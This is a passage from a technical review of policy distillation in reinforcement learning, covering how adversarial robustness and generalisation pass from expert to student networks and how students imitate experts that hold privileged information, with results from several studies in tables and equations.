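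Kalra and colleagues compared transferred attacks with random noise of the same size. In the can task, a pattern made for a diffusion policy reduced the simplest policy's success to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. In the cube task, the same kind of transfer had little effect. Success was 93%, compared with 100% under random noise. The policies used the same type of image-processing network and learned the same tasks, which could explain why they shared weaknesses.

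To find out how much of a shared weakness comes from distillation, researchers could train two experts separately until they have similar returns. They would label the same states with each expert's actions and train one student on each set of labels, starting both students with the same architecture and weights. Then they would test both students against disturbances designed to attack each expert. If each expert's disturbances hurt its own student more than the other student, that is evidence that the students inherited weaknesses from their experts.

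For example, suppose disturbances made for expert A reduce the return of A's student by 60% and that of B's student by 50%. Only the difference of 10 percentage points would be evidence of inheritance from A. Ojha and colleagues tested image classifiers, using a student trained without an expert as the control, and found a corresponding difference of about 4 to 8 points.

### When robust experts produce fragile students

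A student trained only on correct observations can be fragile even if its expert is robust. In *Robust RL with LLM-Driven Data Synthesis and Policy Adaptation for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to drive a car in a simple highway simulator. GPT-3.5 withstood disturbed observations better than an ordinary Q-network trained on recorded driving. They then trained a small student on the recorded actions and rewards from a mixture of GPT-3.5's driving and random driving, and let the student practise in the simulator. On a three-lane road, the student scored 19.79 without an attack and 1.26 under a PGD attack.

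Wu and colleagues penalised the student for departing from the recorded action under the worst disturbance they could find. With this penalty, the student scored 20.42 without an attack and 14.77 under attack. The penalty helped much less in denser traffic on five lanes, where it raised the score under attack from 0.79 to 1.62.

The paper attributes the improvement partly to the language model's robustness. But the penalty uses only actions recorded with correct observations, and three-quarters of the recorded data came from random driving. The student never learned how the language model responds to false observations, so the same penalty might work just as well with a fragile expert.

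Including disturbed inputs in training doesn't always solve the problem. The best evidence comes from image classification, where *adversarial distillation* trains a student to match a robust expert's probabilities on images altered to fool the student. Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that a more robust expert can produce a less robust student, although the usual expectation, stated in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), is that distillation can transfer part of the expert's robustness.

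The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with a limit of 8/255. The table compares four experts, which all used the same method to teach students of the same design. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

| Expert's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Share of training images on which attacks transfer |
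|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |

A student of the same design trained on disturbed images without an expert reached 46.46%, so learning from the most robust expert was worse than having no expert. The expert's size doesn't explain the pattern, since the expert that scored 63.38% was much smaller than the one that scored 64.20% but had a less robust student.

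The last column is the share of images on which an attack made for the student affects the expert in roughly the same way as the worst attack on the expert itself. Where attacks don't transfer, the expert tends to remain very confident about images that fool the student. Students of such experts overfitted, and their robustness kept improving on the training images while declining on new ones. To test the effect of confidence separately, Lee and Chung mixed the correct labels into the outputs of one of the better teachers. As the targets became more certain, the students' responses to attacks became less stable and they overfitted more.

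### Confidence the student cannot justify

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to features that the expert can use and the student can't. They trained 60 networks of the student's design, using ten random seeds for each of six methods. At their most robust, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. For a much larger design, the number was 1,559. A large expert can therefore be confident about an image because of features that a small student can't represent.

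A case with two categories shows why this does harm. If the expert's probability for the correct category is p and the student's is q, the loss pushes the student's score for that category with a strength of p − q. Suppose the student can't use any real feature of the image, so q is 0.5. If p is 0.99, the push starts at 0.49 and continues until the student matches the expert. The student can match it only by memorising accidental details of that image, and an attacker can later exploit its sensitivity to those details. If p is 0.5, the student already matches the expert, so the loss doesn't push it to memorise anything.

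Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer student network that could not use one of two informative features. With the confident expert, the student still learned the other feature, but under attack it failed on about half or more of the new images containing that feature. With an expert that was uncertain about images with the feature the student could not use, this error approached zero.

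On CIFAR-10, one confident and one uncertain expert each taught students using five methods of adversarial distillation. The confident expert's students averaged 40.68% robust accuracy and the uncertain expert's 50.59%, although both groups classified about 85% of undisturbed images correctly. The two experts differed in more than their confidence, so the earlier experiment with mixed labels is better evidence about the cause.

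The explanation also suggests a remedy in which each training image gets a weight that increases with the expert's uncertainty about its disturbed version. Lee and Chung had tested this in 2025. With the most robust expert, it raised the student's robust accuracy from 44.94% to 50.34%.

### From image classifiers to policies

The same mismatch could arise when a large robot policy teaches a small one. Fischer and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both trained their students on the expert's single best action, which treats the expert as completely confident. If Lee and Chung are right, this should be risky for a student that can't use the expert's features. The problem may not have appeared in Fischer and colleagues' experiments because the student had the same design as the Q-network. Repeating those experiments with much smaller students, and comparing single-action labels with action probabilities,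 would test this.

Memorisation may be less of a problem in student-driven distillation, because the student keeps reaching new states, whereas the CIFAR-10 students saw the same 50,000 images repeatedly. A student trained on a fixed record, such as Qu and colleagues' 100,000 states, is closer to the CIFAR-10 case.

The robust accuracies also can't be converted into returns. Every test image counts equally toward accuracy, but a policy's mistake may be harmless in one state and ruin the episode in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that, unlike in classification, the effects of disturbances compound over an episode.

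Lee and Chung's remedy, giving more weight to states where the expert is uncertain, may transfer less well than their explanation. A policy can be uncertain because several actions are equally good, and it may be most confident in the critical states that VIPER weights heavily. The remedy could then make the student practise the choices that matter least.

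## Can an expert that fails on new tasks teach a student that succeeds on them?

An expert that fails on new tasks may still act correctly on its training tasks, and the demonstrations can all come from those tasks. A student trained on these demonstrations then sees none of the expert's failures. The student's behavior on a new task depends on how it extends the expert's actions to unlabelled states.

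Weltevrede and colleagues proved a bound on how much return such a student can lose. Their theorem requires the expert to be optimal only on the training tasks. The expert could act as badly as possible on every new task without affecting the bound, because nobody queries it there.

### What the theorem assumes

Their running example is a robot arm with a shoulder joint, an elbow joint and a hand that has to reach a target. The shoulder is on a circle around the target, at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the training tasks and at any angle in the new tasks.

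The theorem relies on symmetry between tasks. Every state that the optimal policy reaches in a new task must be a rotated copy of a state it reaches in a training task, and the best action must be the same in both. This holds for the arm because its actions are joint torques, and rotating the whole scene doesn't change the torques it needs. It would not hold for an arm mounted on a wall, where the effect of gravity depends on the arm's angle. The training rotations must also form a closed set, meaning that one rotation followed by another always gives a rotation in the set. Rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a closed set, but 0, 90 and 180 alone do not, because 90 followed by 180 gives 270. The demonstrations must also include each state at every training rotation.

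The theorem also requires smoothness. L_T limits how far apart two next states can be, relative to the differences in state and action that led to them. L_R limits the difference in reward in the same way, and L_π limits how sharply the student's action changes with the state. The theorem needs γL_T(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, where γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, and a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1, L_T has to be below about 0.5. Under the same action, any two states must then end up at most about half as far apart after one step, which isn't true of many real systems.

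The student is the average of N networks, each trained from different random weights until it matches the expert on every training state. The proof treats actions as single numbers and assumes that each network's layers are infinitely wide. Real layers have finite width, but this assumption gives a formula for the average network after training. Its output in a new state is a weighted sum of the expert's actions in the training states, with weights that depend on how similar the training states are to one another and to the new state.

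### The two terms of the bound

Let J* be the optimal return on the new tasks and J_N the return of the averaged students. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J^* - J_N \le \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\big)}\left(\kappa\,c_1 + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The number κ measures how poorly the training rotations cover the possible ones. It is the mismatch between the worst-covered rotation and its nearest training rotation. For n evenly spaced rotations, κ = 2 sin(90°/n), which is 1.41 for two rotations, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight. The second term shrinks as the number of students grows. With ten students it is 32% of its value for one student, and with a hundred it is 10%. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the network design and the training states, and c₂ also depends on δ.

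The proof has four steps:

1. Turning a state by one of the training rotations only reshuffles the training states, and the reshuffled states have the same labels. The average of infinitely many networks therefore gives the same action before and after the turn. For any other rotation, its action changes by at most κc₁.
2. On the training states, this infinite average equals the expert's action, which is optimal there. Each state in a new task is a rotated training state with the same optimal action, so the average is within κc₁ of the optimum.
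3. An average of N networks differs from the infinite average by an amount that shrinks with √N, as the error of any sample mean does.
4. Smoothness limits how much return an error in the action can cost.

The fraction in front can be very large. It equals 1,000 times L_R if γ = 0.99 and γL_T(1 + L_π) = 0.9, and the bound may then exceed the most return the student could lose. Covering more rotations also changes c₁, which depends on the training states, so a smaller κ doesn't strictly guarantee a smaller bound. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller bound need not mean a higher return, and they ran experiments to test whether it does.

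### A robot arm at new angles

For the arm, they trained ordinary small networks and repeated each test with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average returns.

| Rotations in training | Students averaged | Return on training tasks | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

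Both terms of the bound correspond to real gains. Coverage mattered more here, since one student trained on eight rotations did better than the average of a hundred students trained on four. All the students did about equally well on the training tasks, so their training returns did not show these differences.

However, this expert would not have failed on the new tasks. It was a hand-written timetable that applied one pair of torques for 12 steps and another pair afterwards, which should work wherever the shoulder is because the task is symmetric. The experiment tests how students extend actions to new angles, and the theorem extends the conclusion to experts that would fail at those angles.

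More rotations usually mean more training tasks, which may not be available. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried a harder version in which the arm's starting pose also varied, with only four combinations of shoulder position and pose in training. A student trained on these four scored 0.39 on new combinations. Adding demonstrations of each pose at each of the four shoulder positions, as the symmetry argument recommends, raised the score to 0.48. Adding the same number of randomly chosen poses instead raised it to 0.49. Variety seems to have helped even when it did not follow the symmetry, although all three scores remained far below the training returns of 1.11 to 1.20.

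### Ten students in four rooms

The second environment, Four Rooms, has no obvious symmetry. An agent in a grid has to pass through doorways to reach a goal, and levels differ in the positions of the doorways, the agent and the goal. The expert trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels. It scored 0.92 on those levels and 0.74 on 200 new ones. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so these scores are roughly the shares of levels solved.

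The expert had learned with Explore-Go, which Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation*. At the start of each episode, a separate agent that ignores the reward explores for up to 50 steps, and the expert takes over from wherever it stops. The expert therefore practises from many more starting points than an ordinary agent would.

For distillation, Weltevrede and colleagues collected 500,000 states in three ways. The first set came from the expert's ordinary episodes. The second came from episodes that the wandering agent began and the expert finished, with only the expert's part recorded. The third came half from ordinary expert episodes and half from wandering. Every student learned the expert's action probabilities in the recorded states.

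Students trained on the two more varied sets earned significantly higher returns on new levels than students trained on the ordinary episodes. Averaging ten students helped with every set. In one comparison, a single student scored 0.72 on new levels and the average of ten scored 0.84. The ten students trained on episodes that the wandering agent had begun also did significantly better than the expert. Collecting those episodes took about a million steps, or 12% of the expert's training.

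Using students reduces the amount of practice needed but saves little computing time. One student took about 10 minutes to train and the expert about two hours, so training ten students in a row takes almost as long as training the expert. The comparison is also between ten student networks and a single expert. Averaging ten experts might bring a similar gain, but each would need 8 million steps of practice.

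### Why a fresh network can generalise better than its expert

The theorem doesn't explain why an expert that is right on its training tasks would fail elsewhere. One reason may be that in reinforcement learning, a network's inputs and targets change during training. At first, an agent sees only states near the start, and it reaches others as it improves. The returns it has to predict also change, because they depend on its policy. It learns to predict them partly from its earlier, less accurate predictions.

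In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) tested whether such changes do lasting damage. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, where they could control exactly what changed. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, they altered the training set and gradually restored it. They then trained for 1,500 more passes on the complete, correct data.

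| Training data during the first 1,000 passes | Final error on training images | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random wrong labels, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small share of the images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks ended up almost perfect on the training images, but those with a disrupted start did worse on new ones, even after the long final phase. Igl and colleagues then trained fresh networks on the disrupted networks' answers to the training images, without the true labels. The fresh networks did as well on new images as a network with an undisturbed start. The disrupted networks were useful teachers because about 99.8% of their answers on the training images were right.

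To explain the damage, Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps using features it has already learned if they are good enough for the new data, even when better ones are available. They tested this with networks that trained on altered data and then on correct data. Early features that supported an accuracy of only about 30% on the correct data did little lasting harm, apparently because the network replaced them. The network seems to have kept features that supported about 60%, and these did much more harm.

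The same paper applies the idea to agents with Iterated Relearning (ITER), which replaces the agent with a freshly trained student several times during reinforcement learning. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER raised the average score on new levels. In the game Climber, it did so without raising the score on the training levels, which suggests that the students generalised better rather than just learning the game better. But ITER's students also learn from the reward, and they did worse without it, so these results are weaker evidence about copying than the image experiment is.

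Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more specific reason. Many agents learn their value estimates by *temporal-difference learning*. This adjusts each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lyle and colleagues split the error in the estimates into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number λ, which is close to 1 if neighbouring states have similar values and close to −1 if the values flip from one step to the next. After training time t, the remaining share of the error in a pattern is

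$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the exponent is −0.01t for λ = 1 and −1.99t for λ = −1, so the jagged pattern disappears 199 times as fast as the smooth one.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states with true values of 11 and 9, and both estimates start at 0. The smooth pattern is the average, 10, and the jagged pattern is the deviation of 1 above and below it. At t = 1, temporal-difference learning has recovered 86% of the jagged pattern but only 1% of the average, so the estimates are 0.96 and −0.76. Learning directly from observed returns would have recovered 63% of both, giving 6.95 and 5.69.

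A network generalises when an update for one state also changes its outputs in similar states. Early in training, targets that differ sharply between neighbouring states discourage this, because an update that is right for one state is wrong for its neighbour. Lyle and colleagues measured the effect by updating a network on one state at a time and recording how its estimates for the other states changed. By this measure, networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards generalised less between states than networks with random weights. Training had made them behave more like lookup tables, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Training did not have this effect in games where the networks received no reward.

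A student can skip this stage because it learns from the finished expert. Lyle and colleagues trained experts on ten levels of each Procgen game and distilled them into fresh networks. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels stayed the same or narrowed. Scores on new levels clearly improved in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight, but the effect varied greatly between games.

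The improvement may have other causes. Igl and colleagues note that distilling a classifier into a new network of the same design can increase accuracy even if the classifier's training data never changed, possibly because probabilities are easier to learn from than single labels. Learning from probabilities can't explain the recovery in their own image experiment, where the students saw only the expert's top answers, but it could have contributed to Lyle and colleagues' results. Starting with a new network also isn't always enough. In the Four Rooms comparison, the single student scored 0.72 on new levels, slightly below the expert's 0.74, and only the average of ten students was clearly better.

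### Many narrow experts, one broad student

Several experts can also teach a student something that none of them has learned. Suppose a robot should push right when a position x is positive and left when it is negative. The robot reads both x and a second value, c, which equals x on level 1 and −x on level 2. An expert trained on level 1 learned to push right when c is positive, and one trained on level 2 learned to push right when c is negative. Each expert always pushes the correct way on its own level and the wrong way on the other.

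Neither expert's rule fits both sets of demonstrations, but a student trained on both can fit them all with "push right when x is positive". On a third level, where c is random noise, the student still succeeds, while each expert is right only half the time. If the student had trained only on level 1, x and c would have predicted the expert's actions equally well, and it could have learned to use either.

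Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, using a pendulum that an agent has to swing up and balance. Three numbers describe the pendulum completely. The researchers added 27 others, including mixtures of the first three that differed from level to level, noisy mixtures that were the same on every level, copies of other readings, and pure noise. They trained one expert on each of 12 levels, then trained a single student on the outputs of all 12 experts, with the student's own policy choosing the moves.

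The experts' outputs depended on the three true readings and on many of the mixtures and copies, while the student's depended almost entirely on the true readings. Four experts were enough to remove most of the dependence on the mixtures and copies. The student needed more experts to perform well on new levels, where its average score eventually reached that of an individual expert.

The student also grouped states more clearly by the action they required. A linear classifier identified the right action from the student's last hidden layer 95.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the experts. When the student learned from only two experts, the figure was 91.6%, almost no improvement. The variety of levels may matter more than the number of experts. A single network trained by reinforcement learning on all 12 levels would also have to find a rule that works on every one. A practical advantage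 of training narrow experts first is that a single level may be much easier to learn.

Merging is less effective if the student can tell the levels apart. If level 1 had a blue background and level 2 a red one, the student could fit all the demonstrations by following c on blue and doing the opposite on red. That rule wouldn't cover a level with a green background. Games played from images contain many such clues.

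Guillet and colleagues also trained experts on single levels, 50 in each of three Procgen games. These students learned to reproduce information from the experts' internal layers as well as their outputs, so they had more to learn from than actions. In CoinRun and Jumper, the student roughly matched the experts on all 50 levels, although most experts could not solve one another's levels. In BigFish, the student did worse than the experts.

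The CoinRun student solved more than half of 100 new levels, mainly by running right and jumping as often as possible, but it usually failed when an enemy stood in the way. In BigFish and Jumper, almost no student succeeded on new levels. Guillet and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training levels and partly to the lack of a simple policy that works on all of them.

Their measurements also show that relying on fewer inputs doesn't guarantee success on new tasks. In BigFish, 37% fewer pixels strongly affected the student's output than the experts' output, but the student still failed on new levels. In CoinRun, where the student generalised best, the reduction was only 4%.

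In *guided policy search*, a method from robotics, the experts adapt to the student. Each expert is a simple controller calculated for one starting situation, such as one position of an object the robot has to pick up. The student is a neural network that learns from all the controllers. The method then recalculates each controller with a penalty for departing from what the network does, and repeats both steps. The penalty keeps the controllers from demonstrating solutions that the network can't reproduce. Such demonstrations caused the wasted leaves in the frozen-lake trees.

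*Generalist-specialist learning* instead starts by training one agent on all the tasks until it stops improving. Copies of that agent then specialise in small groups of tasks, and their demonstrations help the original improve further. Because the specialists begin as copies of the same agent, they may be less likely to learn incompatible behaviours than experts trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their humanoid robot's experts separately, one for each skill.

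### When the experts are wrong or disagree

All these methods rely on the experts being right on the training tasks. Suppose the expert for the robot arm is off by the same amount e in every training state and at every rotation, but still visits the states that an optimal policy would. The students then converge to the wrong action, and step 2 of the proof gives an error of up to e + κc₁ instead of κc₁. Adding rotations or students would not reduce e. If the errors differ between rotations, the labels are no longer symmetric and the proof doesn't apply. When a student learns from all the experts, errors that differ between them may partly cancel, but errors they share will not.

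Experts can also conflict when none of them is wrong. For example, two experts might walk around a circular track to a goal on the far side, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, by equally short routes. A student that matches the average of their action probabilities goes each way half the time. If it chooses again at every step, it needs 100 steps on average to get 10 squares from where it started, while either expert needs 10. A student that could tell which expert to follow would avoid this on the training tasks, but it would have no way to choose on a new task.

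Weltevrede and colleagues found in Four Rooms that conflicting labels can hurt behaviour cloning on new levels. Their students copied the recorded actions in a dataset that was half expert episodes and half wandering, so half of their labels came from an agent that was not trying to reach the goal. The average of ten such students scored 0.91 on the training levels but only 0.20 on new ones, where a single student scored 0.15. Students that learned the expert's action probabilities in the same states had no such conflict. They did better on new levels than students trained only on the expert's ordinary episodes, so the wandering agent's states were useful when the labels came from the expert.

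## What if the expert knows something the student cannot see?

A single expert can also give a student conflicting labels by acting on information the student doesn't have. Suppose an expert driver has a map, while the student has only a camera. The expert turns left at one junction and right at another that looks identical, and the student cannot tell why from the camera images.

Engineers often give experts such *privileged information* on purpose. A simulator tracks every object's exact position, and an agent usually learns faster from these positions than from images. The student has to rely on the sensors of a real car or robot.

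### Two doors and a sign

Suppose one of two doors, chosen at random in each episode, has a reward of 1 behind it, and the other has nothing. The agent may open only one door. A sign shows which door is right, but walking over to read it carries a penalty of 0.1. The doors look the same to the student, but the expert knows the right one from the start, so it opens that door immediately and earns 1.

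Half of the demonstrations open the left door and half open the right. A student that copies them opens each door half the time and earns 0.5 on average. It would earn 0.9 if it read the sign first. But the expert has no reason to read the sign, so none of its demonstrations include reading it, however many the student gets.

The distillation loss even penalizes reading the sign. A student that opens each door half the time has an average loss of −ln 0.5, about 0.69, at the starting position, which is the lowest possible. If it read the sign 10% of the time and opened each door 45% of the time, its average return would rise to 0.54, but its loss would also rise, to 0.80.

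Asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, doesn't help. If a partly trained student happens to read the sign, the expert's labels can teach it to open the correct door. But at the starting position, the expert's label is always one of the doors, so the labels there train the student to stop going to the sign.

The expert's value estimates look more promising, but they leave out the value of gaining information. They give the return from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. Averaged over the two cases, that return is 0.5 for opening either door and 0.9 for reading the sign. Walking over to a blank wall would also return 0.9 if it reduced the return by the same amount as reading the sign, because the expert would still know the right door.

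Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, compared cloning with DAgger in simulated tasks where the expert saw more than the student. In Corners, the agent has to reach one of a grid's four corners, and only the expert knows which. Cloning succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as picking a corner at random would, and DAgger succeeded 38% of the time. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn to look around, while the expert sees all the neighbouring squares and never needs to turn. Cloning succeeded 12% of the time and DAgger 15%. Students that learned from the reward, without an expert, succeeded every time in both tasks.

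In a third task, CollectHealth, DAgger raised success from 28% to 84%. A student can still learn from extra labels how to recover from its own mistakes, even when the labels can't supply the missing information. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the experts, both methods matched or came close to the experts in every task. This is good evidence that the failures came from the missing information.

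### The imitation gap

Let f(s) be everything the student can observe or remember in state s. If two states have the same f(s), the student must give the same action probabilities in both. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the student with the lowest distillation loss is

$$\pi_{IL}(a|o) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[\pi_E(a|s)\,\big|\,f(s)=o\big],$$

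where μ is the distribution of the training states. When the student observes o, it gives each action the expert's average probability over all the states that look like o.

The proof groups the training states by what the student observes. Within a group, the student's probabilities are the same in every state, so its average loss depends only on the expert's average probabilities and is lowest when the student's probabilities equal that average. The result assumes that the student can represent every policy based on its observations, so a larger network would not help. More demonstrations only give a more accurate estimate of the average.

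Weihs and colleagues call the difference between π_IL and π_E the *imitation gap*. Mammadov and colleagues use the term for the resulting loss of return, which is the expert's return minus the student's. In the two-door example this loss is 0.5. Even the best student would lose 0.1 because it has to read the sign, and the other 0.4 comes from copying the expert.

The average of several good policies can be a very bad one. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and the expert knows which end. Suppose the corridor has 21 squares and the student can see one square in each direction. Its best plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But until an end comes into view, the expert's labels are "left" half the time and "right" the other half. A student that matches those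 frequencies at every step wanders at random and takes 91 steps on average.

In this corridor, asking for more labels could even do harm. In the expert's own episodes, every move goes in the same direction as the one before. A student that remembers its last move could learn from these episodes to keep going the way it started. Labels for the states the student itself reaches would weaken that habit, because the expert's choice in those states doesn't depend on the student's last move.

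### Letting the reward take over

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, *adaptive insubordination* or ADVISOR, has the student copy the expert where copying is possible and learn from the reward elsewhere. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[w(s)\,L_{copy}(s) + (1-w(s))\,L_{reward}(s)\big], \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha D_{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{aux}(\cdot|f(s)))}.$$

The auxiliary policy π_aux receives the same observations as the student and is trained only by imitation. The weight w is close to 1 where π_aux can match the expert and close to 0 where it can't. The constant α controls how quickly w falls as the match gets worse.

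In front of the two doors, the expert gives one door a probability of 1 and the auxiliary policy gives it 0.5. The divergence is ln 2, so w is 2^(−α), or 1/16 if α is 4. The reward then has almost all the weight, and the student can learn by trial and error that reading the sign increases its reward. Once the student has read the sign, the auxiliary policy can predict the expert's choice, so w rises towards 1 and the student learns from the expert's labels which door to open.

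Weihs and colleagues tested the method on thirteen tasks. Eight were grid worlds in which the agent had to cross rivers of lava or get around walls. The other five were a game with four doors, a task in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, a two-dimensional version of the corridor, and two navigation tasks in realistic simulated buildings.

In the Poisoned Doors game, one of three unlocked doors gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2. Only the expert knows which is which. A fourth door always gives 1 but needs a ten-digit code, which is the same in every episode. A student that copies the expert perfectly picks an unlocked door at random and gets −0.67 on average. Its best policy is to learn the code and open the fourth door.

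Two of the grid worlds closely resemble the example with the sign. The grid is dark until the agent uses a switch, but the expert already knows the shortest path and never touches the switch. The table gives average rewards on four of the tasks for the best method of each type, after a search over ten random training settings.

| Task | Reward alone | Imitation alone | Both, without adaptive weights | ADVISOR |
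|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| Lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava in the dark, with a switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Walls in the dark, with a switch | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

On the ordinary lava task, the expert also knew the whole grid, yet imitation did well. Privileged information does less damage if the student can usually see enough to choose the same move as the expert. In the simulated buildings, students trained with ADVISOR reached a given location 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those trained with reward alone and 76.7% for those trained with imitation alone. When students had to search for an object instead, those trained with reward alone found it slightly more often than those trained with ADVISOR, 31.6% against 29.9%, and those trained with imitation alone found it only 13.6% of the time.

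The basic form of ADVISOR needs an expert that can label new states, but Weihs and colleagues also tested a version that learns from recorded demonstrations and the reward. Recordings may leave out information the expert acted on. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a teacher who adapts lessons to each pupil's learning style, which isn't recorded. A program that copies the records learns a single way of teaching for all pupils with the same grades and background.

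The recordings still narrow the search. If there were ten doors and the expert had only ever opened two, a student could ignore the other eight. Balazadeh and colleagues' method estimates from the demonstrations how likely each value of the hidden information is. The student then guesses a value, acts on it, and revises its guess according to the reward. This works only if the hidden information stays the same while the student learns. If the reward moved to a new door in every episode, past rewards would not help the student find the next one.

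### Limiting what the expert knows

Another approach is to train an expert that can't use information the student lacks. Mammadov and colleagues have one network turn the expert's observation into a list of numbers, and a second network do the same with the student's observation. Training makes the two lists agree when they describe the same moment and differ when they describe different moments. Information that only the expert has doesn't help the lists agree, so the networks tend to leave it out. The expert then learns a policy that takes its list as input, and the student later runs the same policy on its own list.

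In Corners, an expert trained this way has to search the corners as the student would. The expert and the student both succeeded every time. A separate network used to predict the target corner from the expert's list was right 25.4% of the time, close to chance, but it always identified the agent's position correctly. The networks that produce the lists must not be trained on the reward. When Mammadov and colleagues trained them on it, the expert still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28%.

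A less informed expert can also make a better teacher when the student learns from ordinary demonstrations. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained students to find as many objects of a given kind as possible in simulated homes. One expert knew where every object was, while the other had to enter rooms to find out and used experience from other homes to choose which room to try next. With 2,000 steps, the fully informed expert found 100% of the objects and its student found 65.5%, while the less informed expert found 98% and its student found 72.7%. With 400 steps, the gap between the students widened, to 45.0% against 58.0%. The experts also planned differently, so their knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

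### Blindfolding the demonstrator

Hiding information from the expert can help even when the student has that information. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) collected demonstrations from people who could see only part of a task. The recordings contained the full view, so the blindfold affected the demonstrators' behaviour but not the student's observations.

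One task was the Procgen maze game, in which a mouse has to find cheese. Ordinary demonstrators saw the whole maze and took the shortest path. Blindfolded demonstrators saw only a small area around the mouse, so they had to explore, and their demonstrations averaged 52 steps instead of 29. Zisselman and colleagues trained students with memory on 2,000 demonstrations of each kind, from 100 mazes.

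Finding the cheese is worth 10 points. On new mazes, the student trained on ordinary demonstrations averaged 3.35, and the one trained on blindfolded demonstrations averaged 6.37. Little of the gain came from the blindfolded demonstrations being longer and so containing more training data. Training on more than twice as many ordinary demonstrations, with slightly more total steps than the blindfolded ones, raised the score only to 3.65. A student in an earlier study, trained on a million steps from a neural expert in 200 mazes, scored 4.46.

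The other task was to insert a peg into a matching hole with a robot arm, which a person steered using images from cameras on the arm. A mask hid the shape of the hole, so blindfolded demonstrators had to turn the peg and try different angles. The table shows success rates for students trained on square and star-shaped pegs and tested on two new shapes. In two rows, random image noise replaced the mask.

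| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | Student's success, plus-shaped peg | Student's success, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Zisselman and colleagues argue that a demonstrator who lacks some information about the task must explore, and that a way of exploring works on more tasks than a direct solution does. In a maze, the first step of the shortest path can depend on the whole layout, and a student can memorise the shortest paths through 100 mazes without learning to solve a new one. The rule "follow this corridor and turn back at a dead end" depends only on the surroundings and the recent past, so it applies in any maze.

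They also proved a bound on the return the student loses on new tasks, relative to an optimal policy for each. Up to constant factors, it is

$$RT\left(e_E + e_{fit} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\ln(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\ln(|\Pi|m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

m is the number of training tasks, n is the number of demonstrations per task, and |A| is the number of possible actions. I measures how much information about the particular task goes into the demonstrator's decisions. Halving I shrinks the square-root term as much as doubling m. The term e_fit is the share of recorded actions that the student fails to reproduce, and e_E is how often the demonstrator departs from an optimal policy.

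A blindfold can raise e_E, because exploring takes extra steps. Zisselman and colleagues argue that e_E can still be zero if the only reward is for eventual success, since slow and fast solutions then receive the same reward. In the two-door example, reading the sign reduces the reward by 0.1, so a blindfolded expert would receive less than an informed one. The bound also multiplies every error by the episode's length T, so in long tasks it can easily exceed the most the student could lose, which makes the experiments better evidence than the theorem.

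All the demonstrators in these experiments were people, and Zisselman and colleagues recorded the peg insertions themselves. A person who can't see the hole starts feeling for it, but a network trained with a clear view may fail if someone covers part of its input. An opaque expert would probably have to train with that part covered before it could demonstrate useful exploration.

### When extra knowledge helps

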